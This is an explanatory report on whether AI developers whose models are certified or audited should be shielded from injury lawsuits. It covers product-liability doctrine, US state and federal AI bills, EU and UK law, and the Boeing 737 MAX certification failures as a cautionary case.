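# Certified but unsafe products and the case against liability shields for compliant AI developers

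## What is a compliance safe harbour, and how much does a certificate normally count in court?

A compliance safe harbour, or shield, is a legal rule that protects a company from paying for harm if its product held a certificate or met an approved standard. Some US states have such rules for products that meet federal safety standards, and federal law has a similar effect for certain vaccines and medical devices. Legislators and policy writers have proposed shields for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 813 tied legal protection for developers to certification by an outside body. The proposals matter most for catastrophic harm, which AI bills typically define as 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of property damage.

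Whether a liability shield is wise depends on how often certification misses a danger and on who pays when it does. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a certified aircraft, killed 346 people, and 72 died in the fire at Grenfell Tower in London, where the cladding had a certificate. American courts have also rejected claims from patients injured by approved drugs and devices. The effect of a shield depends on what the law does without one. In most courts, a certificate helps the defendant but does not settle the case.

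### What a certifier vouches for

Certification is a formal finding, by a regulator or an authorised body, that a product or process meets a stated standard. The certifier may be a government agency, as when the US Food and Drug Administration approves a new drug, or a private body, often paid by the manufacturer, as with many electrical goods and building materials. It may also be the manufacturer's own staff. The Federal Aviation Administration does not have enough staff to examine every part of an airliner, so it lets Boeing employees make many findings on its behalf, which is called delegated certification.

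A certifier claims only that a design or sample met the standard on a certain date, based on the evidence then available, which is less than buyers tend to suppose. The certifier makes no promise about hazards the standard omits or changes the manufacturer introduces later, and does not rule out that a careful manufacturer could have done better. Much of the evidence comes from the manufacturer, so a gap or falsehood in its file can carry over into the certifier's finding.

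Suppose a federal agency requires portable electric heaters to switch off when they fall over, and its laboratory checks this by tipping each model onto a wooden floor. One model passes and the agency certifies it. In a carpeted bedroom, the same model falls over, and the deep pile holds the safety switch in, so the heating element stays on. A tenant named Rosa is severely burned, even though everything in the certificate is true.

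Rosa can sue the maker under two main theories. In negligence, she must prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her burns. In strict liability, she must prove that the heater was defective and that the defect caused her burns, however careful the maker was. The two theories differ less when the complaint is about a product's design. In Texas, for example, a claimant alleging a design defect must show that the product was unreasonably dangerous, given its usefulness and risks, and that a safer alternative design existed.

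### Five things a certificate can do

Where compliance carries the least legal weight, it is only evidence. Rosa has to prove her whole case. The maker shows the jury the certificate, her expert testifies that the same model kept burning when tipped onto carpet, and the jurors weigh the certificate against the testimony.

Under a rebuttable presumption, once the maker proves that the heater met the standard and that the standard dealt with the risk in question, the court must presume that the maker is not liable. Rosa then loses unless she overturns the presumption, and the statute may specify what she must prove to do so. If she must prove that the standard was inadequate, she has to challenge the agency's work as well as the heater.

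An affirmative defence is harder for the maker to establish but protects it more. The maker must plead and prove every condition the law sets for protection. These might include that the certificate was in force, that the heater in the bedroom matched the certified design, and that the company hid nothing from the certifier. Rosa can contest each condition and demand documents to do so. But if the maker proves them all, it wins, even if she has shown that any careful company would have tested on carpet.

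A complete bar removes the claim. The maker produces the certificate and asks the judge to dismiss the suit, often before Rosa has seen any internal test reports. What the engineers knew about carpets no longer matters unless the legislature has made an exception, such as for fraud on the certifier. Rosa will then usually have to prove the fraud with little access to the records that would reveal it.

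Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, can have the same result, because most American injury claims arise under state law. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Chambers, 2026), a guide for practitioners, says this happens when Congress expressly displaces the state rule, when the state rule conflicts with federal law, or when Congress has closed the field to the states. Rosa would then be arguing about the meaning of a federal statute. Only Congress could lift this bar, whereas her state legislature could repeal one it had enacted itself. Preemption was the deciding issue in the lawsuits of patients with approved medical devices.

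In legal usage, these labels overlap. A defendant generally has to raise preemption as a defence, and Texas courts treat whether a presumption applies as an affirmative defence. The practical differences are who must prove what and whether the injured person can still win after the maker has proved compliance.

### The ordinary rule

Most American courts treat compliance with a statute or regulation as evidence in the defendant's favour, but not as a complete defence. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, publishes summaries of judge-made law called Restatements, which are not binding until a court adopts them. Under section 288C of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a defendant who complied with a statute or regulation may still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken additional precautions. Under section 4(b) of the Restatement (Third)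 on products liability, judge and jury may likewise consider compliance when deciding whether a product is defective, but compliance does not rule out a defect as a matter of law. Wittlin (2025), in *Evidence of Compliance*, calls this the traditional answer and describes compliance as "generally admissible and probative, but not dispositive".

In court, breaking a safety rule counts for much more than following it. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person who violates a statute without excuse is negligent if the statute was meant to prevent that type of accident and protect that class of victim. Section 4(a) of the products Restatement, quoted in Law Journal Newsletters (2017), similarly treats a product that fails an applicable safety regulation as defective. Following a rule, however, doesn't rule out fault. A driver who breaks the speed limit is at fault, but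 one who keeps to it in thick fog may be at fault too.

Courts have good reasons to treat the rule as a minimum. A regulator writes one standard for a whole class of products, sometimes years before anyone builds the model that causes harm, and the maker usually knows its own design better than the regulator does. Rosa's heater is an example, since nobody at the agency thought about carpet.

Some courts depart from the usual rule, in both directions. Primerus (2017), a network of law firms, cites decisions in which proof of compliance was enough for the defendant to win without a trial, including a Virginia case about a private industry standard. By contrast, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court (2023) held in *Sullivan v. Werner* that evidence of compliance with industry and government standards is inadmissible in strict liability cases, so a jury there may never hear of the certificate. Only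 a small minority of states exclude such evidence.

Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, accepts that compliance is "not ordinarily a complete defense", but argues that courts sometimes give it more weight because they defer to a regulator that has already made the policy decision on which the injury claim depends. They do so out of respect for the regulator's role and because it may be better placed to decide. On this view, Rosa's prospects depend on what the agency's files show about its decision. If its experts considered a carpet test and rejected it because it would add a lot of cost and very little safety, a court has reason to side with the maker. If the subject never came up, there is no decision to defer to. Geistfeld takes this to answer the complaint that tort law ignores expert regulators. It also means that a certificate's weight should vary with what the certifier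 examined, which a blanket shield does not allow for.

### A presumption at work: *Honda v. Milburn*

Texas goes further than the ordinary rule by statute. Since 2003 a manufacturer whose design met a mandatory federal safety standard has had a rebuttable presumption that it is not liable, so long as the standard "governed the product risk that allegedly caused harm". The claimant can rebut the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public from unreasonable risks, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information to the government. The Supreme Court of Texas's 2024 decision in *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn* shows how strongly the statute can protect a manufacturer.

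Milburn, aged 23, was riding in an Uber in Dallas, in the middle seat of the third row of a 2011 Honda Odyssey. The seat belt hung from the ceiling, and its lower end could detach from the seat so that the seat would fold flat. That end was loose when she buckled the belt across her body, so her lap was unbelted. A pickup truck hit the van, the van rolled over, and the shoulder strap caught her neck, leaving her quadriplegic. In tests that her lawyers ran, 50 of 53 people fastened the unanchored belt wrongly.

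The jury found that Honda had designed the van negligently, that the belt met the federal standard, and that the standard was inadequate. It put her losses at about $37 million and assigned 63% of the responsibility to Honda, and the trial court ordered Honda to pay just under $26 million. The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two, and Milburn recovered nothing from Honda. She had settled with the other defendants before trial.

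The majority reasoned that proof of a bad design cannot also count as proof of a bad standard, because the presumption would then protect nobody. Milburn needed evidence about the regulator, such as evidence that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets the federal standards for vehicles, had overlooked the danger of misuse, looked only at cost or misjudged the trade-off, or that later injuries and studies had made its decision out of date. The agency's published comments of 2004 weakened her case, since they discussed misuse and the agency still allowed detachable belts in seats of this kind. One of her two experts had not read the standards. The dissenters would have counted the same evidence on both questions. The court never decided whether the evidence of negligent design was sufficient, so Honda might also have won on other grounds.

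The Texas legislature, not Congress, created this protection. Under federal law, the vehicle standards are minimum standards, and complying with them does not exempt a maker from liability at common law.

The presumption does not always apply. In an earlier case, *Kia Motors v. Ruiz*, the same court refused to apply it to an air bag that had failed to open, because the federal crash tests measured how well air bags protect people when they open, not how often they fail. Rosa's lawyers would make the same argument about wooden floors.

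The court listed ten other states with similar presumptions, but these vary widely in strength. In Kansas a claimant can rebut the presumption by proving that a reasonably prudent seller could and would have taken additional precautions, which is close to the ordinary rule. Law Journal Newsletters notes that in Texas and Michigan, compliance raises a presumption for the maker but non-compliance raises none against it.

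### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) leans the opposite way. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December). Liability is strict, and software counts as a product unless it is free and open-source and is developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. The preamble, in the Council of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), classes AI system providers as manufacturers and states that a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the resulting harm.

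A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person may expect or that the law requires. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The court considers safety requirements among many other circumstances, so compliance can help the maker, but it creates no presumption. However, if the claimant shows that the product failed a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, the court must presume a defect, and the maker has to rebut it. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The preamble gives machine learning, and the need to explain the inner workings of an AI system, as examples of such complexity.

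The directive contains a compliance defence, but a very narrow one. The maker must prove that the defect "is due to compliance of the product with legal requirements", and according to the preamble, compliance must be precisely the reason for the defect. The defence protects a company that could not obey the law and make a safe product at the same time. Rosa's claim would fail if the law had required every maker to fit one type of switch, and that type jams on carpet. But if the law left the maker free to fit a better switch, the defence fails, whatever certificate the heater carries.

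A developer of novel technology may get more use out of a separate defence, for defects that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed. Member states may withdraw that defence for particular kinds of product, but they may not add a shield of their own. Article 15 prohibits national law from limiting or excluding liability to the injured person, and the preamble mentions financial caps as an example. A national statute that excused certified AI developers therefore could not defeat a claim under the directive. Claims cover only harm that individuals suffer through death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, though someone else may sue on a victim's behalf or after taking over the victim's rights, as an insurer might. A company whose business was ruined by an AI failure would have to sue under other law.

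Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is similar. A product is defective when its safety "is not such that persons generally are entitled to expect". *Consumer Protection Act 1987 at a glance* (Oxford University Press) describes this test as the part of the Act that courts have analysed most. The Act covers goods and electricity and does not mention software. Under section 4(1)(a), the maker has a defence if it shows that the defect is attributable to compliance with a requirement imposed by or under an enactment, or with an obligation that Britain kept from EU law. Following a voluntary standard, or holding a private certificate that no enactment requires, does not establish this defence and counts only as evidence.

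## Which AI bills would protect compliant developers, and what became of them?

Several American bills have tried to give certificates more legal weight in AI cases than the ordinary rule does. California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, has the longest history. Under the March 2025 version, a certificate would have defeated an injury claim outright. Legislators weakened this to a presumption, then removed the presumption. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, which is close to what most courts would have held without it.

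### The defence in SB 813

Under the bill's March 2025 text, California's Attorney General would designate private certifiers called multistakeholder regulatory organisations (MROs), which later drafts renamed independent verification organisations (IVOs). An applicant would have to submit a plan for auditing AI models and for dealing with certain dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that copy themselves out of their developer's control. The Attorney General would judge the plan, the staff and the applicant's independence, but could not change the plan. A designation would last three years.

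Developers could choose whether to apply for a certificate, and the reward was legal protection. A developer sued for personal injury or property damage had an affirmative defence if an MRO had certified the model or application at the time of the injury. The only exception was for claims of intentional misconduct, so a claimant who proved negligence, or even recklessness, would still lose. The law firm Pillsbury called this protection a "certification shield" and advised clients to include it in their plans for defending lawsuits.

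Unlike the Texas presumption, the defence applied even if the standard had not addressed the risk that caused the harm. The developer of a model that an MRO had tested mainly for cyberattack risks would have had the same protection in a case about dangerous medical advice.

SB 813 also protected defendants who had never applied for a certificate. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for a 29 April hearing, gives the example of a developer that obtains a certificate for a self-driving system and sells it to a fleet operator. The operator notices serious safety problems but sends the vehicles out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover from neither company. The MRO might lose its designation, and the staff could think of only one other possible defendant, the Attorney General who had designated it.

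The staff described this as "near total immunity". They also saw a perverse incentive for companies that use certified systems. Such a company could be sued only for intentional misconduct, so it would do better not to look for dangers at all.

### Sponsor and opponents

The sponsor was Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent testing of AI. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who became a policy fellow at Fathom, helped devise the idea. Fathom told the Judiciary Committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations with the expertise to become MROs, so it was asking for a law that might give it a role as a certifier. Twenty-one individuals supported the bill, including academics who argued that independent experts could revise safety standards faster than a government agency.

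Two groups opposed it, for different reasons. The trade associations objected to the certifiers and the standards, not to the shield itself. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" had no objective meaning, and thought the Attorney General's office lacked the technical knowledge to choose certifiers. TechNet, which represents technology companies, preferred established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and feared that industry would have too little say.

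Consumer and children's groups objected to the shield. Three of them wrote jointly that if an armed AI drone accidentally brought down a passenger plane, the developer would escape liability so long as it had not meant to shoot the plane down, even if the Attorney General had already begun to remove the certifier's designation. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people bringing claims, argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed a good standard, so a defence would make a difference only when the standard was bad.

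That last argument is slightly overstated. Supporters want a defence in large part because it also spares a careful company the cost and uncertainty of a trial. But the argument is right about the cases in which the claimant loses most, and the law California eventually passed follows the Consumer Attorneys' approach.

### How the defence disappeared

At the bill's first policy committee hearing, in April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a developer had taken reasonable care if an MRO had certified its model. According to the committee's analysis, he did so in response to the concerns that the staff had set out. The committee then approved the bill by ten votes to none.

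The new wording reduced the protection in three ways. Only developers could use the presumption, so the fleet operator in the staff's example would have had to defend its own conduct. The presumption concerned care, so it did not obviously help a developer against a strict liability claim. And a claimant could overcome it with "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption". A Californian claimant would have needed only evidence about the developer, such as an internal email in which an engineer warned of the danger, whereas Milburn had to attack the standard itself in Texas. The presumption would have mattered most to claimants without such evidence, perhaps because their case ended before they could obtain the developer's documents.

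The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) considered what the change would cost. The committee's staff put the cost of a court day at about $10,500 and thought the presumption might encourage people to sue who otherwise would not. They did not explain why a rule that favours defendants would encourage lawsuits. They also predicted that cases would become more complex, which is easier to accept. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the committee placed the bill on its suspense file on 12 May, where it holds costly bills for a later decision. The bill went no further that year.

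In October 2025 Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that a new version would follow in 2026 with a different type of legal protection. But the January 2026 version offered no legal protection. It created a state commission on AI standards, which would designate the certifiers, now called IVOs. The summary in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no defence or presumption, although the section on costs still describes the old presumption, apparently carried over from 2025. The analysis gives no reason for the removal. The 2025 objections are the most likely explanation, since the consumer groups still opposed the bill and the Judiciary Committee had already rejected the stronger form.

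Without the shield, the bill offered little to the companies it was meant to attract. TechNet now complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives". The Senate still passed the bill on 27 January by 31 votes to 7.

The Assembly brought liability back in a much weaker form. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, lists the clause about audits being relevant but not conclusive among the amendments McNerney had accepted in response to feedback. By then, the Consumer Attorneys, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the other consumer groups of 2025 were no longer listed as opponents. TechNet and a Los Angeles-area business association still opposed the bill, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended. The supporters now included the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment group,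 and Mothers Against Media Addiction.

The remaining criticism was about who would write the standards. The Chamber doubted that a seven-person commission could cover fields as different as medicine and finance. TechNet warned of conflicting rules between states and pointed to an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. The final version dropped the commission and gave its work to the existing Government Operations Agency. On 30 August the Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6, and the Senate accepted the changes with no votes against.

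### What the California law now does

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not require developers to hire an IVO. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the requirements for becoming an IVO, according to the enacted text reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for removing an IVO that misrepresents facts or has a conflict of interest.

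Section 8898.4 covers lawsuits claiming that a defendant's AI system caused harm. If the defendant had an audit carried out under a standard the agency has identified, that fact counts as evidence, much as it would under the ordinary rule. However, the wording leaves little room for a ban like Pennsylvania's on such evidence.

The clause refers to "the fact that an audit has been performed" and does not mention the result. An audit that found serious failings could therefore help the claimant. The law also defines an audit narrowly, as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor might find that a developer had a sound procedure for reporting incidents without testing whether its model would help someone make a weapon. A good lawyer for the victim would ask what the audit had covered, and the audit might lose most of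 its weight as a result.

Under another provision, a company is not liable merely because it failed to follow one of the standards. The standards are voluntary, so a company that skips an audit breaks no law. The text still allows a claimant to argue that a careful developer would have had an audit.

### Illinois: a shield for the largest harms

SB 3444, which Illinois legislators considered in 2026, came much closer to a shield for catastrophic harm, and it did not require a certifier. A frontier model developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had published a safety and security protocol and transparency reports, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer could also qualify by accepting certain EU safety requirements or by reaching a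 suitable agreement with a federal agency.

The exception for recklessness made the Illinois shield narrower than the Californian defence of March 2025, which only intentional misconduct could defeat. Oddly, the Illinois shield also applied only to enormous harms, whereas California's defence covered injuries of any size. A developer could be sued in the ordinary way if its carelessness killed one person, but would be protected if the same carelessness killed a hundred. The condition was also easy to meet, since a developer could publish a protocol without an outsider checking that it worked.

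OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026, though it later disavowed the shield. Anthropic opposed the bill. Both companies supported a different bill, SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed in May and sent to Governor JB Pritzker. By July he had signalled that he would sign it.

SB 315 applies to large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and pay a third party to audit their compliance each year. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs. Its report must describe any significant departures from the law's requirements and the developer's explanation for them. The developer must publish a summary of the report, and the Attorney General may see the full version.

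Under SB 813 as Fathom first proposed it, a developer would have accepted an audit in return for protection, while in Illinois the audit is a legal duty. An Illinois audit report can also be used against the company that paid for it. Unless a statute provides otherwise, a jury could weigh it under the ordinary rule, and a report that lists departures from the developer's own plan would help a victim's lawyers.

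### Proposals in Congress

A federal shield would matter more than a state one, because Congress can displace injury claims throughout the country. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a limited federal shield, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, for AI tools that professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use in serving clients. A developer would be immune from civil claims over a tool's errors if it had published the specification that governs the model's behaviour and a model card, which describes how the model was trained and tested. It would also have to tell the professionals about the tool's known limits. The immunity would not cover recklessness, fraud or wilful misconduct.

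If a doctor relied on a diagnostic tool that missed a tumour, the patient could not sue a developer that had met these conditions, but could still sue the doctor, who is supposed to have used independent judgement. That division makes some sense in a clinic, but it has little relevance to catastrophic harm, where the victims are usually strangers with no professional between them and the model.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to a summary by the Assembly committee's staff, the draft would require large frontier developers to hire an IVO twice a year, and a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs. The audits would go further than California's, because an IVO would also judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate. The Center could refer problems to the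 Attorney General. The draft's liability shield would protect the IVOs rather than the developers.

The same staff quote an essay from that month in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for mandatory testing. He compared frontier models with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and proposed regulating them the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. The regulator could then keep a model off the market if it failed to meet high safety standards, which is a far stronger power than California's agency has.

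The table shows how differently these proposals treat compliance.

| Proposal | What must be complied with | Legal effect | Harms covered | Exceptions and limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 | Certification by an MRO, in force at the time of injury | Affirmative defence for any defendant | Personal injury and property damage | Intentional misconduct | Replaced after the April 2025 hearing |
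| California SB 813, May 2025 | The same | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The same | Developers only; contrary evidence overcomes it | Stalled in the Senate in 2025 |
| California SB 813, as enacted | Audit under a standard that the state agency has identified | Relevant evidence, not conclusive | Any harm that a claimant attributes to an AI system | Voluntary; no liability solely for missing a standard | Law since 9 September 2026; in effect from 1 January 2027 |
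| Illinois SB 3444 | Published safety protocol and transparency reports, or an accepted substitute | Immunity for the developer | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Intentional or reckless conduct | Introduced; the legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Published risk plan and yearly outside audit | A duty on the developer, with reports open to the Attorney General | Catastrophic risks | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Before the governor in July 2026 |
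| RISE Act | Published model card and specification; warnings to professionals | Immunity for the developer | Harm from errors when professionals use AI for clients | Recklessness, fraud, wilful misconduct | Introduced in the US Senate in June 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Twice-yearly audits by a licensed IVO | A duty on the developer; a shield for the IVO | Risks under the developer's safety framework | Large frontier developers | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

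## How was the Boeing 737 MAX certified as safe, and how were the families compensated?

On 8 March 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX 8, a new version of an airliner it had first approved in 1967. On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa and killed 157. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

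Boeing and the FAA both suggested after the crashes that the certification had followed the rules. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, replied that two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the regulatory system "fundamentally flawed". The families did not need to show that the certification had broken the rules, because in US law a certificate does not generally defeat a claim that an aircraft's design was unsafe.

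### How MCAS worked

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), these changes led Boeing to add the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the aircraft would handle like its predecessors. A wing stalls and loses lift when its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, grows too large. The new design tended to raise the nose further as a stall approached.

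MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally tilt, or trim, the stabiliser with a switch on the control column so that the aircraft flies steadily without constant pushing or pulling. Moving the column works the elevator, which consists of smaller hinged panels on the stabiliser's rear edge. If the stabiliser tilts too far, the elevator can't overcome it, however hard the pilot pulls.

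The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. When that sensor showed a high angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down, even if the reading was false. On the Lion Air aircraft, a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor and nobody had caught the error.

The FAA (2020) described how MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in its account of the aircraft's return to service. A pilot who felt the nose drop would press the trim switch to bring it back up, which reset MCAS. If the sensor was still wrong, the software pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. Each push moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. If the pilots corrected a little less than MCAS had added, the difference built up with every cycle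 until the elevator could no longer hold the nose up.

Pilots could stop MCAS by switching off the stabiliser's electric motor, but they then had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser. This took more force at higher speeds and for larger corrections. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor and landed safely. The failure was therefore survivable, as Boeing had assumed, but a certifier needed to judge whether ordinary crews would reliably manage it with several other alarms sounding.

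Many aircraft lacked a warning that might have helped. Boeing had meant every MAX to show a message when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the message worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display.

### How its authority grew

A version of MCAS already flew on a Boeing military tanker based on the 767, which is partly why Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new or novel. On the MAX, they first designed it for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. This first design activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could tilt the stabiliser by only about 0.6 degrees.

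During flight tests, Boeing found that the MAX also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and it extended MCAS to cover those conditions. Because an aircraft can approach a stall slowly without any unusual g-force, Boeing stopped requiring high g-force for MCAS to activate. A single false angle-of-attack reading could then trigger the software. Control surfaces also have less effect at low speed, so the engineers raised the limit on stabilizer movement to about 2.5 degrees per activation, roughly four times the original.

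The best account of how certification handled the change to MCAS is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a team that the FAA convened with members from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Boeing's safety assessment covered Revision C of the MCAS software requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The reviewers found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had concluded that high speed was the critical case and that the low-speed addition therefore needed no new assessment.

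### The assumptions in the hazard assessment

Even an up-to-date assessment would have relied on weak assumptions about how quickly pilots respond. FAA guidance for test flights commonly allowed a pilot one second to notice a malfunction and three more to react, and Boeing used those four seconds as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move a little over one degree, which a pilot could easily correct. If the pilot took ten seconds, it would move the full 2.5 degrees.

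The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the four-second figure. Unlike test pilots, an airline crew on a routine flight does not know which fault is coming. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer delays, even when the pilots expected the event. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken about ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result "catastrophic".

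Boeing also assumed that several false activations would be no worse than one, because the pilots would fully restore the trim after each one. The accident sequence depended on the pilots not fully restoring it.

The assessment also used generous numbers. Under FAA guidance, a failure classed as hazardous must be rarer than about one in ten million for each hour of flight. Boeing classed a false MCAS activation as hazardous only during unusual manoeuvres, and it multiplied the failure rate by the one-in-a-thousand chance that an aircraft would be flying that way. A system that failed once in 10,000 hours would therefore come out at one in ten million and pass. The reviewers said this was not a standard industry method. Both aircraft crashed after ordinary take-offs, and for ordinary flight Boeing had put the same failure in a less severe class, on the grounds that pilots would correct it.

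### Boeing's staff as the FAA's certifiers

The FAA delegates certification work to companies through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Employees in a special unit of each company sign findings for the FAA. They remain on the company's payroll, and the FAA is supposed to supervise them.

During the MAX's certification, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, and was responsible for five families of Boeing aircraft as well as the findings the FAA had not delegated. The FAA at first let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans, and delegated more as the project went on. It originally kept the safety documents that covered MCAS, but later delegated those too.

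The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered that heavy delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays properly involved. Most countries' aviation authorities delegate, and the system had helped to produce a very good safety record, with about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it, and the reviewers believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

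They also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's certifying staff. An employee with a concern had to try to resolve it inside the unit first. Boeing let employees contact FAA engineers directly on some technical questions, but the employee then had to send the unit a summary of the conversation.

The Transportation Department's inspector general similarly concluded in the 2021 report *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

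### What the FAA and the pilots were not told

The FAA knew that MCAS existed. But Boeing certified the MAX as a change to an existing aircraft, so the description of MCAS was scattered among many revisions of older documents. Different FAA groups received different parts and did not discuss them with each other. Boeing never updated its certification plans to describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds. It sent the FAA a summary of its hazard analysis, without the underlying assumptions, when the design was already too advanced for the FAA to influence.

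The FAA's rules for changed aircraft made this easier because they required Boeing to assess the parts it had altered and the areas those changes affected, but not every interaction across the aircraft. FAA staff worried that the many small differences from the previous 737 might together call for more pilot training. Boeing answered that FAA guidance did not require anyone to consider cumulative effects, and the FAA accepted this answer in January 2016.

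Boeing was selling the MAX to airlines as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly after a short computer-based course, with no simulator sessions. A powerful new system that acted by itself would have put that promise at risk.

An early draft of the pilots' operating manual described MCAS, but Boeing removed the passage in early 2016, at about the time it extended the software to low speeds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no formal process requiring specialists from all the relevant disciplines to agree to the removal. The manual contained most of the operating procedures, but the FAA did not have to approve it. The FAA group that decided on pilot training therefore could not assess what training pilots needed for MCAS.

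Boeing's technical justification was that MCAS worked in the background and that pilots already had a checklist for a stabiliser that moved when it should not. But in its 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS.

### After the first crash

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for handling the fault to their flight manuals. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed three months later. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 but did not revoke its certificate.

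The FAA made every finding related to MCAS itself before approving the redesign in November 2020. More than 40 of its staff worked full-time on the review, for a total of over 60,000 hours. The new software compares readings from both sensors, pushes the nose down only once for each high-angle event and stops while the pilots still have enough control to recover. These were ordinary design ideas, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that Boeing had access to published guidance on fail-safe design from the start.

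Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that, during the second review, Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### Why the certificate did not block the lawsuits

An American aircraft maker needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, before it can sell an airliner. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive Corp.* (2016), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that this approval does not by itself bar a state jury from finding the design defective.

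David Sikkelee died in 2005 when his Cessna 172 crashed after takeoff in North Carolina. His widow, Jill, sued the engine's manufacturer, Lycoming, and others, claiming that a faulty carburettor design had let fuel flood the engine. Lycoming held an FAA type certificate for the engine. The trial judge ruled largely in its favour, reasoning that federal law occupied the whole field of aviation safety and that the certificate established compliance.

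The appeal judges disagreed. Congress had told the FAA to set minimum standards, and the Federal Aviation Act preserves other legal remedies. In 1994 Congress passed a law barring many suits over small aircraft more than 18 years old, which would have made little sense if federal law already barred claims about aircraft design. The certificate showed that Lycoming had met the minimum, and state law could require more.

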